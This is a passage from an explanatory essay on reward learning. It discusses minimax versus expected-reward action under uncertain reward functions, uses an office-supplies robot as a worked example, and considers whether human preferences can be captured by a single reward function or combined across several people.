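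A language model could supply the prior, P(R), by judging what people are likely to want. It could also serve as the behavioural model, by predicting what someone with particular goals and habits would do. Laidlaw and colleagues propose something like this for training chatbots, with a language model playing a person who has a particular task in mind, but they leave it to future work.

The tests of vision-language models described earlier can't show how well this would work, because they mostly score models on agreement with other viewers, who would presumably be wrong about Mr Hyde.

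Bob is a harder case than Hyde, because people can agree on the facts about him and still disagree about what he wants. Human writing includes both the view that smokers enjoy smoking and the view that addiction has overruled their real wishes. A language model can reproduce either view, and its answer may depend on how the question is worded. It would still be a better source of assumptions than a formula that treats every cigarette as a considered choice. A fair test of the model would use people whose goals the researcher knows independently, as Laidlaw and colleagues knew their players' blueprints, and would include some people with unusual goals.

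### Acting while several rewards still fit

A machine may have to act before anyone has settled the reward function. Most methods pick one that fits the evidence and proceed as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, suggest choosing the action whose worst result, over all the reward functions that still fit, is least bad:

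x = argmin over x′ of [max over R of L(R, x′)]

Here L(R, x′) is the loss from choosing x′ if R is the true reward function.

Suppose the robot that makes office supplies has no idea what its owner prefers. If it makes 90 staples and she wants only paperclips, it loses all 90 points it could have earned. If it makes 50 of each, it can't lose more than 40, so it should do that. If it then learns that a paperclip is worth between 0.4 and 0.6 points to her, 50 of each is still the safest choice, and the largest possible loss falls to 4. Lazzati and Metelli use the safest choice's largest possible loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the task. If that loss is too high, the robot should ask for more evidence before it acts.

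Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot instead maximises the average reward, weighting each possibility by its probability. If it were 90 per cent sure that she wanted only staples and thought she otherwise wanted only paperclips, it would make 90 staples. The cautious robot would still make 50 of each, because it ignores how likely each possibility is. Ignoring the probabilities makes sense when a mistake would be disastrous or when nobody can estimate them reliably.

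Caution only works if the researcher has already excluded absurd reward functions. If he allows every planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, then every action is terrible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. A cautious robot would then have no good option, not even switching itself off.

### Whether there is a reward function to find

All these methods assume that the person has a reward function and that it stays the same while the machine learns it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person also knows what it is. These assumptions are reasonable for a preference about staples. But someone deciding whether to have children may not know what she wants, and may form a preference partly by talking it over. A machine that asks her about it would then be helping to shape her answer.

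Some preferences also can't be represented by numbers. A woman may be unable to choose between becoming a nurse and becoming a cook. If the two careers had equal reward, an extra £100 a year for nurses would make her choose nursing, but she may well remain just as undecided. An algorithm that infers a reward function from her indecision will record the careers as equal, because a reward function has no other way to represent it.

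A good fit to her behaviour doesn't answer this objection, since a researcher can construct a reward function to fit any policy. A defender can say that the function only has to be a useful summary, as it was for the Minecraft houses, and that researchers can add whatever it leaves out. For example, if she returns a book because she promised to, they can include the promise in the state, but only if they know about it.

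Homes and workplaces usually contain several people, so a machine that knew one person's reward function perfectly still wouldn't know what to do there. Jeon and colleagues describe how to combine different people's preferences ethically as an open problem. A robot may know exactly how much one partner wants the bedroom window open and how much the other wants it shut, but it still needs a rule for comparing the two, and it can't get that rule from either partner's behaviour.
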